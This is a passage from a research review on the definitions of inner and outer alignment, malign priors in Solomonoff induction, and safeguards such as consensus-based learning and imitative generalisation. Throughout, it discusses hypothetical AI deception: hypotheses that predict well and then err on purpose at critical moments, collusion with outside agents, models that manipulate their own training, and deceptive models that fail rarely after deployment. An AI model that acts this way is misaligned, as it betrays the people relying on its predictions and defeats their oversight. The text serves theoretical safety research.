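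His second example involves collusion. A hypothesis within a Solomonoff-style predictor acts as an agent seeking influence, and an agent outside wants to manipulate the predictor. Each works out what the other would agree to. The outside agent then produces a particular string of bits, which the hypothesis predicts perfectly. If the string has twenty bits and the rival hypotheses treat each as a coin toss, the colluding hypothesis's weight relative to theirs grows by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. In return, it steers the predictor's later answers in the outside agent's favour. Wentworth again blames the combination of prior and objective, which handles such bargains in a way people don't want.

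Demski answered that Dr Nefarious can be both an inner and an outer alignment problem. Inner alignment means that the internal goal matches the training objective, and outer alignment means that the training objective serves people's needs. These are separate conditions, and a system can fail both. Wentworth accepted this in principle but thought the inner label redundant, because people have to solve the outer problem anyway, and once they have, the only problem left is exploitation of the search.

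Demski replied that the argument can also be made in reverse. Solving the outer problem in Wentworth's sense includes getting the prior right. Christiano worried about a bad prior in Solomonoff induction, and Hubinger worried about its practical counterpart, the inductive bias of learning algorithms. Both call this an inner problem. All of them agree that it must be solved and disagree only about whether to call it outer or inner.

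He also gave a reason to treat malign hypotheses separately from other defects of a prior. Statisticians usually judge a prior by its average error or by how quickly mistakes become rare. But a hypothesis with goals of its own could make very few mistakes and place one where it does the most damage, so a low average error doesn't rule out serious harm. Another commenter proposed a third category, defence against adversaries, arguing that an AI that others are trying to hack isn't misaligned until the hack succeeds.

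Demski and Wentworth moved closer to agreement during their discussion. Wentworth suggested separating the part of a specification that points at things in the world from the part that handles uncertainty. In Demski's rough version, the utility function belongs to the first part and both the search and the prior belong to the second, which would make choosing the inductive bias part of inner alignment. Wentworth found such a separation very plausible, but he remained unconvinced that "optimisation under uncertainty" was the right description of it. Neither had a formal account of the separation.

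### The definitions applied to five cases

Applying the definitions to the same cases gives these results. Except for Wentworth's, the entries for Dr Nefarious are inferred from the definitions, whose proponents may not have considered the case.

| Case | Wentworth | Hubinger (late 2020) | Ngo | Shah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | Outer | Outer if the swap is in the loss, unclear if it is in the data | Outer | Outer |
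| Malign hypothesis in the prior | Outer | Inner | Inner | Inner |
| Distribution shift with no inner optimiser | Outer | Neither (robustness) | Neither (robustness) | Inner |
| Model that corrupts its own training | Inner | Inner | Inner | Inner on his first version, outer on his second |
| Dr Nefarious | Outer | Outer | Outer | Outer if the question comes up in training, inner if it first comes up in use |

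Demski would put the malign hypothesis and Dr Nefarious in both categories. The fourth case is a model that manipulates gradient descent into keeping it even though better-scoring models exist. This case can satisfy Shah's first version, because the reward function may be sound, but it violates the second, because the model already misbehaves during training.

Even swapped labels may not be a failure of outer alignment. Shah asked Finnveden whether a loss function that rewards labeling dogs as cats is still outer aligned. Shah argued that if it isn't, the original loss isn't either, because someone could always improve its categories. Finnveden was inclined to say that a classifier with swapped labels is aligned but less useful than a good one.

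Shah later posed two scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first, an AI system proposes changes to a program, and people reward it whenever they accept a change. Their judgements are always correct during training. After deployment, the system imprisons people and makes them approve worthless changes all day. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. The second scenario is the same, except that the system knew it was in training and wrote useful changes to win people's trust. Almost everyone called this inner misalignment, although it only adds detail to the first scenario.

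To classify the first scenario as outer or inner alignment, we have to say what the objective was. It could have been the quality of the change as a programmer would normally judge it, or the probability that someone would press the button. The two agree on all the training data, so the objective is underspecified. If a definition judges the objective by what it would have rewarded outside the training data, someone has to choose how to extend it there, and that choice has no effect on the trained model.

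### What depends on the label

The label matters because it determines what developers would achieve by solving outer alignment. In Wentworth's sense of the term, they would have the right prior and would need only a search that no model can exploit. In Hubinger's sense, they would have a good loss function but no protection against deception. In Shah's sense, they would have a reward function that encourages good behaviour in training but would still know little about what the model might do in use.

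The choice of definition also affects who is responsible for generalisation. If one team writes the objective and another trains the model, the first team is responsible under Wentworth's definition, and the second under Hubinger's and Shah's. If the teams use different definitions, each could assume that the other is handling the inductive bias.

According to Shah, developers can correct wrong feedback on the training data, but if the feedback was right and the model generalised badly, they need more varied data or a different inductive bias. He nevertheless advises against sorting failures into outer and inner, because many have several causes, and suggests using the distinction, if at all, to structure a plan. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* follows this approach and describes a plan with two requirements. The first is a way of giving rewards that would lead to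 good outcomes if the actual AI maximised them as well as it could. The second is a way of ensuring that the AI robustly tries to maximise them. Because the first requirement concerns a particular AI with limited abilities, it doesn't assume perfect training or infinite data.

None of these choices changes what a given training run produces.

### How people used the terms in 2025 and 2026

Hubinger has changed how he uses the two terms. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models don't generalise in misaligned ways. This definition of inner alignment no longer requires a mesa-optimiser and is close to what he had called objective robustness. He lists three routes to inner misalignment: pre-training alone, reinforcement learning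 that selects a misaligned persona from those the pre-trained model can adopt, and reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world. He now puts the chance that the first would be catastrophic at 1 to 5 per cent, down from 5 to 10 per cent in early 2024. All three routes concern which model training selects, so under these definitions choosing the inductive bias is part of inner alignment.

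*Institutional AI* (2026) similarly calls it an inner failure when the objective is correct but an underspecified training environment leads the model to adopt proxy goals. Wentworth would call the same case an outer failure, because he counts the environment as part of the objective. MIT's course outline *Week 3* groups mesa-optimisation, goal misgeneralisation and deceptive alignment under inner alignment.

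Definitions of outer alignment vary less. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) defines it as correct specification of the AI's explicit objective, and notes that others divide the field into "forward" alignment, which trains systems to meet requirements, and "backward" alignment, which evaluates and governs them afterwards. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) isolates outer misalignment by supposing that a developer can evaluate the objective over the whole population of data, with unlimited computation and no restriction on the possible models. Outer misalignment is the mismatch with the developer's intentions that remains. This setup is close to Hubinger's limit of infinite data, and it leaves no role for inductive bias.

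*Misaligned by Design* (2025) cites Hubinger and his co-authors but uses "inner" and "outer" quite differently. It studies classifiers for which some mistakes are worse than others. The outer problem is to learn probabilities from the data, and the inner problem is to turn those probabilities into predictions that take the severity of each mistake into account. Most writers instead treat learning as part of the inner problem.

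*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) comes closest to Wentworth's view of the specification. It defines the alignment problem as a gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning, which consists of a loss function, a data distribution and a threshold for acceptable loss. A cow detector trained on cows in grassy fields has a bad proxy even if its loss function is right, because it may fail on cows standing on sand.

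Where Wentworth would ask for a better specification, they ask for many partial ones. A developer of self-driving cars might combine a requirement to imitate ordinary human driving with a separate limit on collisions in rare hazards, so that small gains on empty roads can't make up for a crash. The developer trains on some requirements and tests the model on others drawn at random from the same family. By their simplest theorem, about 3,500 fresh requirements and 70,000 fresh examples are enough to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95 per cent confidence, how much worse the model does on the whole family than on the requirements it trained on. (They score each violation by its squared size, on a scale from 0 to 1.)

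The guarantee holds for any model, however its developers trained it, so people can use this kind of test without deciding whether a bad inductive bias is an outer or inner alignment fault. The guarantee covers only requirements that the family can produce. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose a family that captures what people intend, and when a learner will satisfy requirements it has not seen. The second question is also about inductive bias, but it concerns unseen requirements rather than unseen inputs.

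## Idealised theories of induction as the missing specification

If the data and the loss do not determine a learner's inductive bias, one option is to take the bias from a theory of correct inference, which would supply an optimal predictor's prior. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known candidate for such a theory in the 1960s.

### Solomonoff induction and its guarantee

Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a sequence, such as the bits from a sensor. The procedure has four steps.

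1. Choose a programming language that can express any computation. Programs are strings of bits, and no complete program is the beginning of another.
2. Give each program of length n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, the probability that n tosses of a fair coin would spell it out.
3. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the sequence so far.
4. Predict the next bit by a weighted vote among the programs that remain.

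Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and only three programs fit it. One repeats 01 forever and is 10 bits long. The other two are 14 bits long, and after 0101 one prints only zeros and the other only ones. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so the weights are in the ratio 16:1:1 and the next bit is 0 with probability 17/18, or about 0.94. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* weights each hypothesis by the chance that random sampling would produce it, so a hypothesis that many programs express gets the combined weight of all of them. No computer can carry out the full procedure, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever print another bit.

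Programs may also output probabilities instead of definite bits, so every computable predictor Q is somewhere in the mixture. Let P(s) be the probability that the whole mixture gives to a sequence s. Since Q contributes its own share to the total,

P(s) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ · Q(s),

where K is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program for Q. A prior is universal if it satisfies an inequality of this form for every computable Q, with a K that may depend on Q but not on s.

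A bound on the loss follows in two lines. The probabilities that P gives to the successive items of s multiply to P(s), so its log losses on those items add up to −log₂ P(s). Taking −log₂ of both sides of the inequality gives

−log₂ P(s) ≤ −log₂ Q(s) + K.

P's total loss therefore exceeds Q's by at most K bits, however long the sequence is. If K is 100, over a million predictions P does worse than Q by at most 0.0001 bits per prediction on average. The bound holds for every computable Q, including the process that generates the data, if that process is computable.

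However, the bound limits only the total. With K = 100, P may match Q on all but five occasions and on those five give the true outcome a probability 2⁻²⁰ times Q's, about a millionth. Each of these failures adds 20 bits to the total, so the five together reach the bound exactly. The inequality doesn't determine which five occasions these are, so they could be ones where somebody's life depends on the prediction.

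In the three-bit example, if y = x2 is true but the prior favours y = x1, no number of training examples changes that preference. When the input 100 arrives, the forecast is wrong, and the correct label then eliminates y = x1. A forecaster with a universal prior recovers quickly from such mistakes, but only after somebody reveals the right answer. If nobody does, the answer is not part of the sequence and the bound contains no term for it.

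### The choice of programming language

An interpreter for one universal language written in another makes it possible to translate programs between them. If the interpreter takes c bits, translation lengthens a program by at most c bits, so the two priors differ by at most a factor of 2ᶜ. With a 1,000-bit interpreter, that factor could be as large as 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

One can easily build a universal prior that generalises in any way one likes. Suppose we change the rules of an ordinary universal language so that if a program begins with twenty zeros, the machine skips them and runs the rest, and every other program computes y = x2. Random coin tosses now produce y = x2 with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻²⁰, and all other functions share the remaining probability. The prior is still universal, because K has risen by only 20 bits for each of those functions. But after training on 000, 001, 110 and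 111, it gives the label 0 a probability above 0.999999 for the input 100. If we had used y = x1 instead of y = x2, the prior would have predicted the label 1 with the same confidence.

*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether complexity is subjective, given that nobody seems able to define it without this free parameter. The usual reply is that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. A separate objection is that no computer can run the procedure, and the reply is that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the two replies are in tension, because computable approximations do not always converge.

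No computable predictor is universal, so the guarantee holds only for an ideal predictor that can't be run. For any computable predictor, there is a program that works out at each step which bit the predictor gives a lower probability, and prints that bit. The predictor loses at least one bit on every step of this sequence, while anyone predicting with the program would lose nothing.

### Programs that contain agents

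Being allowed to fail a few times would matter less if the failures were random, but Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that they might not be.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes the kind of use that would be at risk. People build an inductor, feed it bits from a sensor, and ask it to predict what a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. They then base an important decision on the prediction instead of waiting the year.

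Christiano's argument begins with two ways a belief about the world can appear in a universal prior. A direct hypothesis is a program that computes the predictions itself. An indirect hypothesis is a program that first constructs a different prior, or an agent who holds one, and then outputs the predictions made with that prior. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, illustrates this with an invented language, python^10, in which a programmer has to type every letter ten times. A Python program of 500 letters would need 5,000 in this language. But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program, and quoted text needs no repetition. A programmer can type exec in forty letters and put the original program in quotation marks. The shortest python^10 program for nearly any task therefore uses exec to run ordinary Python. If python^10 had some security feature that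 Python lacked, these programs would lack it too.

Christiano thinks that "draw a random program" is a rather poor prior. An intelligent agent who knew nothing about its surroundings could improve on it by reasoning. For example, it could rule out the overwhelming majority of programs by considering only worlds that explain why it exists and in which its decisions make a difference. Suppose describing such an agent takes 200 bits, and its improved prior gives the real world 2³⁰⁰ times the probability that the random-program prior does. The indirect hypothesis then outweighs the direct one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

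Xu describes how such agents might arise in a rich universe generated by very simple rules. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. If intelligent beings evolve there, they may work out that "run this universe and read one particular cell at regular intervals" is a short program with significant weight in the prior. They could then control the cell so that it outputs accurate predictions of our data. Solomonoff induction penalises a program's length but not its running time, so billions of years of evolution do not reduce the program's weight. Xu guesses that the rules, the starting position and the reading procedure together take between 10 and 1,000 bytes, compared with about a million bytes of observations by the time anybody uses the inductor to make an important decision.

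These beings don't need to predict well everywhere. Xu supposes that they care only about universes whose inhabitants use a version of the prior that favours them, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and only about the one decision in a thousand that matters. Concentrating on those cases would gain them another 30 to 40 bits, though he offers all these figures as guesses.

Agents like this predict accurately only as a means to their goals, and they might do better by getting an answer wrong at a well-chosen moment. Suppose their program is ten bits shorter than the honest one. It starts with 1,024 times the honest program's weight and keeps that lead while both predict equally well. When an important decision comes, the agents' program gives the true outcome a probability of zero. If no other programs matter, the mixture gives the true outcome a probability of 1/1,025 and loses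 about ten bits. The agents' program then drops out and the loss bound still holds, but people have already acted on the wrong prediction.

Xu also argues that a program which predicts honestly and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches. The program describes a simple universe whose inhabitants devise the strategy themselves, so it needs no instruction to switch.

Christiano later extended the argument to neural networks, which also search a very broad space of hypotheses with a prior that nobody would endorse on reflection. He worried about the deliberate error, and also that a learned system might predict well on questions whose answers people can check but generalise badly to harder ones. He called these problems huge obstacles in theory but said it was unclear how much they matter in practice.

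### Objections to the argument

LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on the subject, published between 2018 and April 2025, and their writers disagree about almost every step.

Shah's point that the malign hypotheses lose their influence with unlimited data follows from the loss bound, because each deliberate error counts against a fixed limit on total error. Wentworth developed this point in a review of Xu's post, arguing that enough data before the first real use must remove the danger, although nobody can compute how much is enough. He added that the bound assumes a computable world. A world that reacts to the inductor's forecasts is not computable, because the inductor isn't. For example, someone could run a copy of the inductor to see its prediction and then make the opposite happen. Wentworth expected that a theory able to handle such worlds would also eliminate the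 malign agents.

A commenter replied that malign behaviour requires only that some important decisions get no feedback and that agents can recognise those decisions. In the three-bit example, the agents need only notice that the first two bits differ. If they predict perfectly on everything else, no amount of data will count against them. Wentworth preferred this account to his own and concluded that developers would need examples with known answers from every class of question that any hypothesis could single out. Even unlimited data from the training distribution contain no such examples, which seriously limits Shah's reply. The commenter nevertheless thought the problem unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, because it arises when a learner is much weaker than the agents in its own hypotheses, and people have other reasons to avoid that situation.

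Michael Cohen, who works on formal guarantees for AI systems, doubts that the malign program would be shorter. In the discussion of his post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), he argued that a treacherous program has to compute the truth and also decide when to depart from it. The part that computes the truth is itself a model, and it ought to be simpler than the whole program. Christiano answered that a part can take longer to write down than the whole that generates it. "Run program X and then run whatever X prints" may be very short even when the printed program is very long, and using the printed program without X would mean writing it out in full. This shows that Cohen's inference isn't valid in general, but not that malign programs are shorter. In the comments on Demski's prospectus, Cohen said he thought picking the single most probable hypothesis would probably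 solve the inner alignment problem in theory, and that he worked on other safeguards in case he was wrong.

The most recent reassessment is Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth had reasoned that if correct inference leads to the conclusion that simulators may interfere with our world, then we ought to believe it, and no attack has taken place. He changed his mind partly because Solomonoff induction ignores the fact that a predictor is part of the world it predicts. The prior makes the inside of a star as likely a source of its data as a robot's sensor, so a direct hypothesis needs extra bits to specify the robot. Simulators would be interested only in decision-makers, so the hypothesis that they produced the data already includes much of that specification. This advantage comes from a mistake in the prior, which makes the prior exploitable.

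Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, because the argument needs many conditions to hold at once. The other universe must be simple and evolve intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants must have vast computing power and care a great deal about influencing other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals who want the same. Our universe must be computable, and we must be able to reason about them. Their hypothesis also loses weight over time, because moments that are simple to specify become rarer and interventions keep not happening.

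A better definition of simplicity might not help much. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and is easier to understand in a more general form. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy had reached a similar view in her review of Xu's post. In her account, the danger arises for any powerful reasoner that favours simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can work out what kinds of civilisation simple universes tend to produce.

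One commenter on Wyeth's post preferred a version of the theory that a computer could run, which limits the length and running time of programs, and pointed out that a similar loss bound applies to it relative to any efficient predictor within those limits. Another commenter replied that hypotheses with goals also have very low average loss, and that the loss from their deliberate errors can stay well below the bound. The example with K = 100 shows that this reply is correct.

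Nobody has counted the programs involved, and one reviewer of Xu's post complained that verbal arguments on either side can't settle how many there are. The existence of hypotheses that predict well and then err on purpose is still a conjecture, but a theorem shows that the guarantee leaves room for such errors, and for ordinary mistakes too.

### Penalties on length, size and time

Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* considers whether some other measure of complexity would rule malign hypotheses out.

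The simplest proposal for excluding malign hypotheses is to favour short ones. A malign hypothesis has to describe a goal and a method of planning as well as the world, so it should be longer than an honest one. Demski gives several reasons to doubt this. If the data come from a world full of people, any good hypothesis already describes goals and planning, and a malign one can reuse that description. Adding a short piece of code might also turn any honest hypothesis into a treacherous one, in which case their lengths would always be close. And Occam's razor supports only the belief that one of the shortest hypotheses is correct, not necessarily the shortest.

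Another proposal is to look for the smallest circuit, measured in logic gates. The hope is that the fastest way to do anything is to look up the answer in a table, and a lookup table cannot scheme. But a table needs an entry for every possible input, which is about a billion entries for 30-bit inputs, and each extra bit doubles the number. Any method that finds the answers in fewer steps gives a smaller circuit, and textbook AI consists largely of such methods. Demski therefore expects the smallest circuits for hard problems to contain sophisticated algorithms. Hubinger and Kosoy have each proposed counterexamples to the idea that the smallest circuits are safe.

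The speed prior is a compromise that penalises both a program's length and its running time. It treats each doubling of the running time as equivalent to one more bit of program, so a 1,000-bit program that runs for a million steps counts as about 1,020 bits. It therefore favours computing 20 bits of information over storing them only if the computation takes fewer than about a million steps. A harsher penalty on time would lower that limit.

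Demski doubts that any setting of the time penalty would exclude dangerous reasoning without excluding useful reasoning. A human brain uses roughly the same amount of processing for each new response, so its total running time grows in proportion to its output, and no system that keeps producing output can have slower growth than that. An air traffic control system that has to run for years could also do the computation needed for a betrayal, such as recovering a password from its encrypted form, a little at a time. According to Xu, Hubinger adds that a fast program may run another program that is slower than it needs to be. For example, one fast way to solve a classification problem is to search for a neural network and then use it. Finding a fast network could add more time to the search than the network would save, so the fastest program overall may use a slow network, which could use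 the spare time for malign ends. Some people think time limits make matters worse, because a system with little time needs goals more to decide what to compute. Demski concluded that nobody yet had good grounds for expecting time penalties to help or to hurt.

All these proposals adjust an ideal prior, and it isn't clear how much we would learn from them about neural networks. A commenter on the prospectus suspected little connection between the universal prior and the bias of trained networks. Either one might be malign while the other is harmless.

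### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

Cohen and his co-authors' method needs only a prior that ranks the right hypothesis somewhere near the top, so they don't try to make the prior favour it over the others. The learner keeps a list of leading hypotheses, acts when they agree, and otherwise asks a person, so underspecification leads to a question instead of an arbitrary answer. In the three-bit example, y = x1 and y = x2 would both be on the list. The learner would answer confidently on 000 and ask about 100, and the reply would eliminate one of the two hypotheses.

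Cohen's post is about imitation learning, in which a system learns to act as a human demonstrator would. The learner deliberately underestimates the probability of every action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act instead. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Taking the lower figure for each action gives 0.6 and 0.1, so the learner asks for help 30 per cent of the time. Cohen and his co-authors prove an upper limit on the probability of an event with the learner in charge, if that event would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. They also prove that requests for help rapidly become less frequent. Both results assume that the prior gives some weight to a correct model of the demonstrator.

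Demski raised five difficulties. Running a hundred hypotheses takes about a hundred times as much computation as running one. A hundred networks trained in the same way may share the same flaw, so their agreement may prove little. The correct hypothesis has to stay on the list even if a rival sometimes predicts better by luck. Disagreements can also appear after an incomputably long time, so no period of supervised practice is sure to be long enough. The fifth difficulty, which Demski considered the deal-breaker, is that a malign hypothesis can choose when to disagree, and so decides when the system stops to ask for guidance. For example, a self-driving car might ask in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre.

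Cohen replied that any search strong enough to find one good hypothesis must already have examined many others, so keeping the runners-up takes little extra computation. If a person would crash the car when handed control at the last moment, an accurate imitator would crash it too, whether or not it asked for help. He didn't believe that even a billion well-timed requests for help could lead to human extinction. He also saw progress in the fact that many malign hypotheses would have to act together to cause a disaster in this scheme, whereas one might be enough with a single Solomonoff predictor. His replies on timing are good for a system that only imitates a person and can wait, but weaker for one that has to act faster than a person can.

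The number of questions the learner has to ask is a separate problem. Christiano described a case with N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N important decisions. On one of these decisions, every wrong hypothesis leads to the same disastrous action. On each of the others, every hypothesis except one wrong one leads to the same harmless action. The learner can't tell the disastrous case from the rest, so it has to ask about all N decisions.

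Kosoy sketched a better rule for yes-or-no predictions. It assumes that malign hypotheses have a total prior probability of at most ε and that the correct hypothesis has at least δ. The learner gives an answer if the hypotheses for it outweigh those against it by more than ε, or if no hypotheses against it remain. Otherwise it asks. While the remaining hypotheses have a total weight far above ε, the learner asks only when there is a near tie, so each question removes about half the weight. After that, each question removes at least one of the roughly ε/δ remaining hypotheses. The learner therefore asks about log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total.

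If malign hypotheses together have a thousand times the weight of the correct one, the second term is about a thousand, and people could answer that many questions. But Christiano thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is at least 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰), which would be too many questions for anyone to answer. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is simpler than the malign one. So the method is practical only if malign hypotheses have no great advantage over honest ones, and Cohen and Christiano disagree about whether that is true of Solomonoff induction.

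### Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism

Solomonoff induction assumes unlimited computing power, and its guarantee requires the true process to be among its hypotheses. No real reasoner meets these assumptions, and two newer theories drop them.

Logical induction applies to a reasoner with limited time. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and treats each probability as the price of a bet. No efficiently computable betting strategy is able to make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Like the bound for a universal prior, this guarantee limits total losses over the long run but permits a finite number of bad mistakes at unpredictable times. Two logical inductors may also satisfy the guarantee while settling on different probabilities for a statement that can never be proved or refuted. In his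 review of Xu's post, Wentworth asked whether the theory would extend the large-data guarantee to worlds that react to forecasts, and said he did not know.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped to develop, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the reasoner judges an action by its worst result over the set. It therefore guarantees good results only relative to that worst case. A related version, infra-Bayesian physicalism, removes the need to specify where in the world the reasoner's sensors are. Kosoy says that this change does not eliminate malign hypotheses but does remove their astronomical advantage. A commenter doubted that this would be enough, because requiring agreement among hypotheses works only if the honest one is within about 30 bits of its rivals. Kosoy suspected that two such reasoners in the same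 universe would have to reach the same beliefs, but had no proof.

Suppose an infra-Bayesian reasoner in the three-bit example assumes that the label equals x1 when the first two bits agree and could be anything when they differ. On the input 100, the forecast with the smallest worst-case log loss is one half. This cautious forecast is better for some purposes than a confident guess, but it results from including both labels in the set. A reasoner whose set contained only y = x1 would forecast 1 with certainty. The theory still needs a prior over such sets, and in the discussion of Cohen's post Kosoy said that specifying the correct one would take us most of the way to artificial general intelligence.

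## Taking the prior from human judgement

Nobody knows how to write a good prior as a formula, but people reveal part of their own prior whenever they judge one explanation more plausible than another. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano proposes collecting these judgements and using them to determine how a model generalizes from its data to new questions. They would replace the default bias of neural networks, which he considers a safety problem.

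### The procedure

Christiano starts with a labelled dataset D of pairs (x, y) and a different set of questions, D*, whose answers are not yet known. For example, D might contain forecasting questions from the last few years with their outcomes, and D* questions about the coming years. The usual method is to train a network on D and apply it to D*. The network's answers then depend on its inductive bias and may be far from what a thoughtful person would conclude from D.

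If D were small, a person could study it and then answer the questions in D*. But D may contain billions of examples. Christiano therefore adds a background text Z, at first just a few pages, that states the lessons of D. For forecasting, it might contain some rules for extrapolating trends and estimates of important quantities. The best Z is the one that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x, Z), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D.

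Prior(Z) is how probable people think Z is before they look at D. The second term measures how well Z explains D. In that term, f(y|x, Z) is a network's estimate of the probability a person would assign to the answer y if they accepted Z without checking it.

Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021) describes a simplified version with four steps, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI.

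1. People judge how plausible various texts are, usually by comparing two at a time, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People answer questions while assuming that a given text is true, and a second model, f, learns to predict their answers.
3. A search looks for the text with the highest total score, called Z*. People keep judging and using the texts the search has reached, so that neither model has to deal with unfamiliar kinds of text.
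4. People use Z* to answer a random sample of questions from D*. A final model learns to imitate these answers and then answers the rest of D*.

The network f learns only from people's predictions, not from the true answers in D. Any fact that improves the score therefore has to go into Z, where people can read it. In Christiano's comparison with a universal prior, the person corresponds to the programming language and Z to the program.

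In Christiano's procedure, Z affects the score on D only through the predictions people make from it. A simpler procedure would be to train a predictor on D, ask it to explain its answers, and penalise explanations that sound implausible, but those explanations might have nothing to do with how the predictor reached its answers.

### Two candidate texts

Barnes's example is classifying dogs by breed. In D, every husky stands on snow, while some of the huskies in D* stand on grass. One candidate text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is an instruction to answer "husky" whenever the lower half of the picture is mostly white.

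Suppose people consider the snow rule about a thousand times less plausible, but find it slightly easier to apply to the photographs in D. With logarithms to base 2, the scores might be as follows:

| Text | Prior | Probability given to the correct label of each photo | Score on 100 photos | Score on 1,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.95 | −17.4 | −84.0 |
| White ground | 2⁻²⁰ | 0.97 | −24.4 | −63.9 |

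The human prior gives the wolf text a fixed advantage of 10 bits, but the snow rule gains about 0.03 bits with each photograph, so it overtakes the wolf text after about 333 photographs. With 100 photographs, the wolf text still wins by 7 bits, and people who use it will recognise a husky on grass, but the snow rule wins with 1,000.

In Barnes's own version the two texts fit D equally well, so the method picks the more plausible one however many photographs there are. It is therefore better at breaking ties than at correcting for data in which the wrong rule predicts slightly better, as with the ink marks around skin lesions. A third text might avoid the problem by stating that huskies look like wolves and that those in D all happen to stand on snow. People could then use the snow as a clue in D and ignore it elsewhere, but the search would have to find that text first.

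### Where the generalisation comes from

The final model trains on random questions from D* and then answers other questions from D*, so its training and deployment distributions are the same. The people who read Z* have already generalised from D to D*. Christiano concludes that the generalisation comes entirely from human beliefs.

A commenter asked whether this only moves the problem, because the model that imitates people has a strange prior of its own. Christiano replied that people can label as many random samples from D* as they like, and that neural networks do well under those conditions. Another commenter still objected to the word "entirely". If two networks with different architectures learn from the same human answers, they will almost certainly disagree on some inputs, and that disagreement must come from the networks.

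The earlier result about rare inputs shows how large this effect could be. If the imitation's excess loss averages only 0.01 bits across D*, it could still average as much as 10 bits on a kind of question that makes up one thousandth of D*. Christiano later explained that he had meant generalisation from one distribution to another. He also expected an image classifier trained in this way to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Barnes adds that if a model is too weak to imitate people well, its limitations will help determine how it generalises.

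### Failures too rare to appear in training

Daniel Kokotajlo raised a more serious problem in the comments on Christiano's post. Suppose a model trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. Although it can't tell training from deployment, it can still give a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N).

The chance that no such answer appears in training is

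(1 − 1/(10N))ᴺ ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90,

and the chance of at least one among the later questions is

1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^(10N) ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63.

If N is 10,000, the model gives a catastrophic answer once in 100,000 questions on average. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one before deployment, testers would need to ask about 300,000 questions, three times as many as the model will answer in use. Log loss depends on the model's probabilities rather than on which answers happen to come up, but it hardly helps, because the policy adds only about 0.14 bits to the total loss over the whole training set, whatever N is.

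Evan Hubinger agreed with Kokotajlo. He wrote that training on real samples from the deployment distribution helps a lot because it makes the model's behaviour correct in the limit, but that with finite data, training can still find a deceptive model that fails some of the time. Christiano accepted that his method guarantees only good average quality. He aimed to reduce the problem to robustness, which might be solved by some generalised form of adversarial training, where inputs that make a model fail are found and used to train it. He argued that without the right prior, people wouldn't even know which answers to count as failures.

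This is a fair account of what the method could achieve, but the remaining problem accounts for much of the worry about malign priors. Another commenter asked how anyone could learn a safe prior with a network whose own prior may be malign. Whatever distorts the network's answers would also have a reason to distort Z and make it look harmless to the people judging it.

### Finding a good text

Developers will use the method only if it works about as well as training a network on D directly. Christiano thought this might be much harder, because a text, unlike a network's weights, has no gradient for the search to follow. He suggested that people could write candidate texts, or propose changes to the current one, while a model learns to imitate them. The method could then search over the model's compact internal representations of texts instead of the texts themselves.

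Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling dog photographs with only a text to help. The text would be extremely long, because it would have to explain how to find edges by calculating with individual pixels. Sighted people already have the necessary skills, but nobody has comparable skills for predicting how proteins fold. Barnes calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

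### Going beyond human level

Even a perfect search would produce forecasts only as good as those of a person who has read a few pages. Someone who had practised on D for years, or an ordinary network, might do better. Christiano therefore proposes making Z as large as a library and helping people use it.

One form of help is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The debaters would cite short passages from Z, so the judge wouldn't need to understand most of it. Another is amplification, in which a person divides a hard question into easier ones and passes them to models that have learned to imitate people working in the same way. If Z were too long to write down, another model could supply it in pieces, starting with a summary and expanding any part on request.

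But someone still has to say how plausible the whole library is. A text is true only if all its statements are true, so Prior(Z) depends on how the statements in Z are related. If Z contains 1,000 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is about 0.00004. If they are 1,000 ways of saying the same thing, the probability is 0.99.

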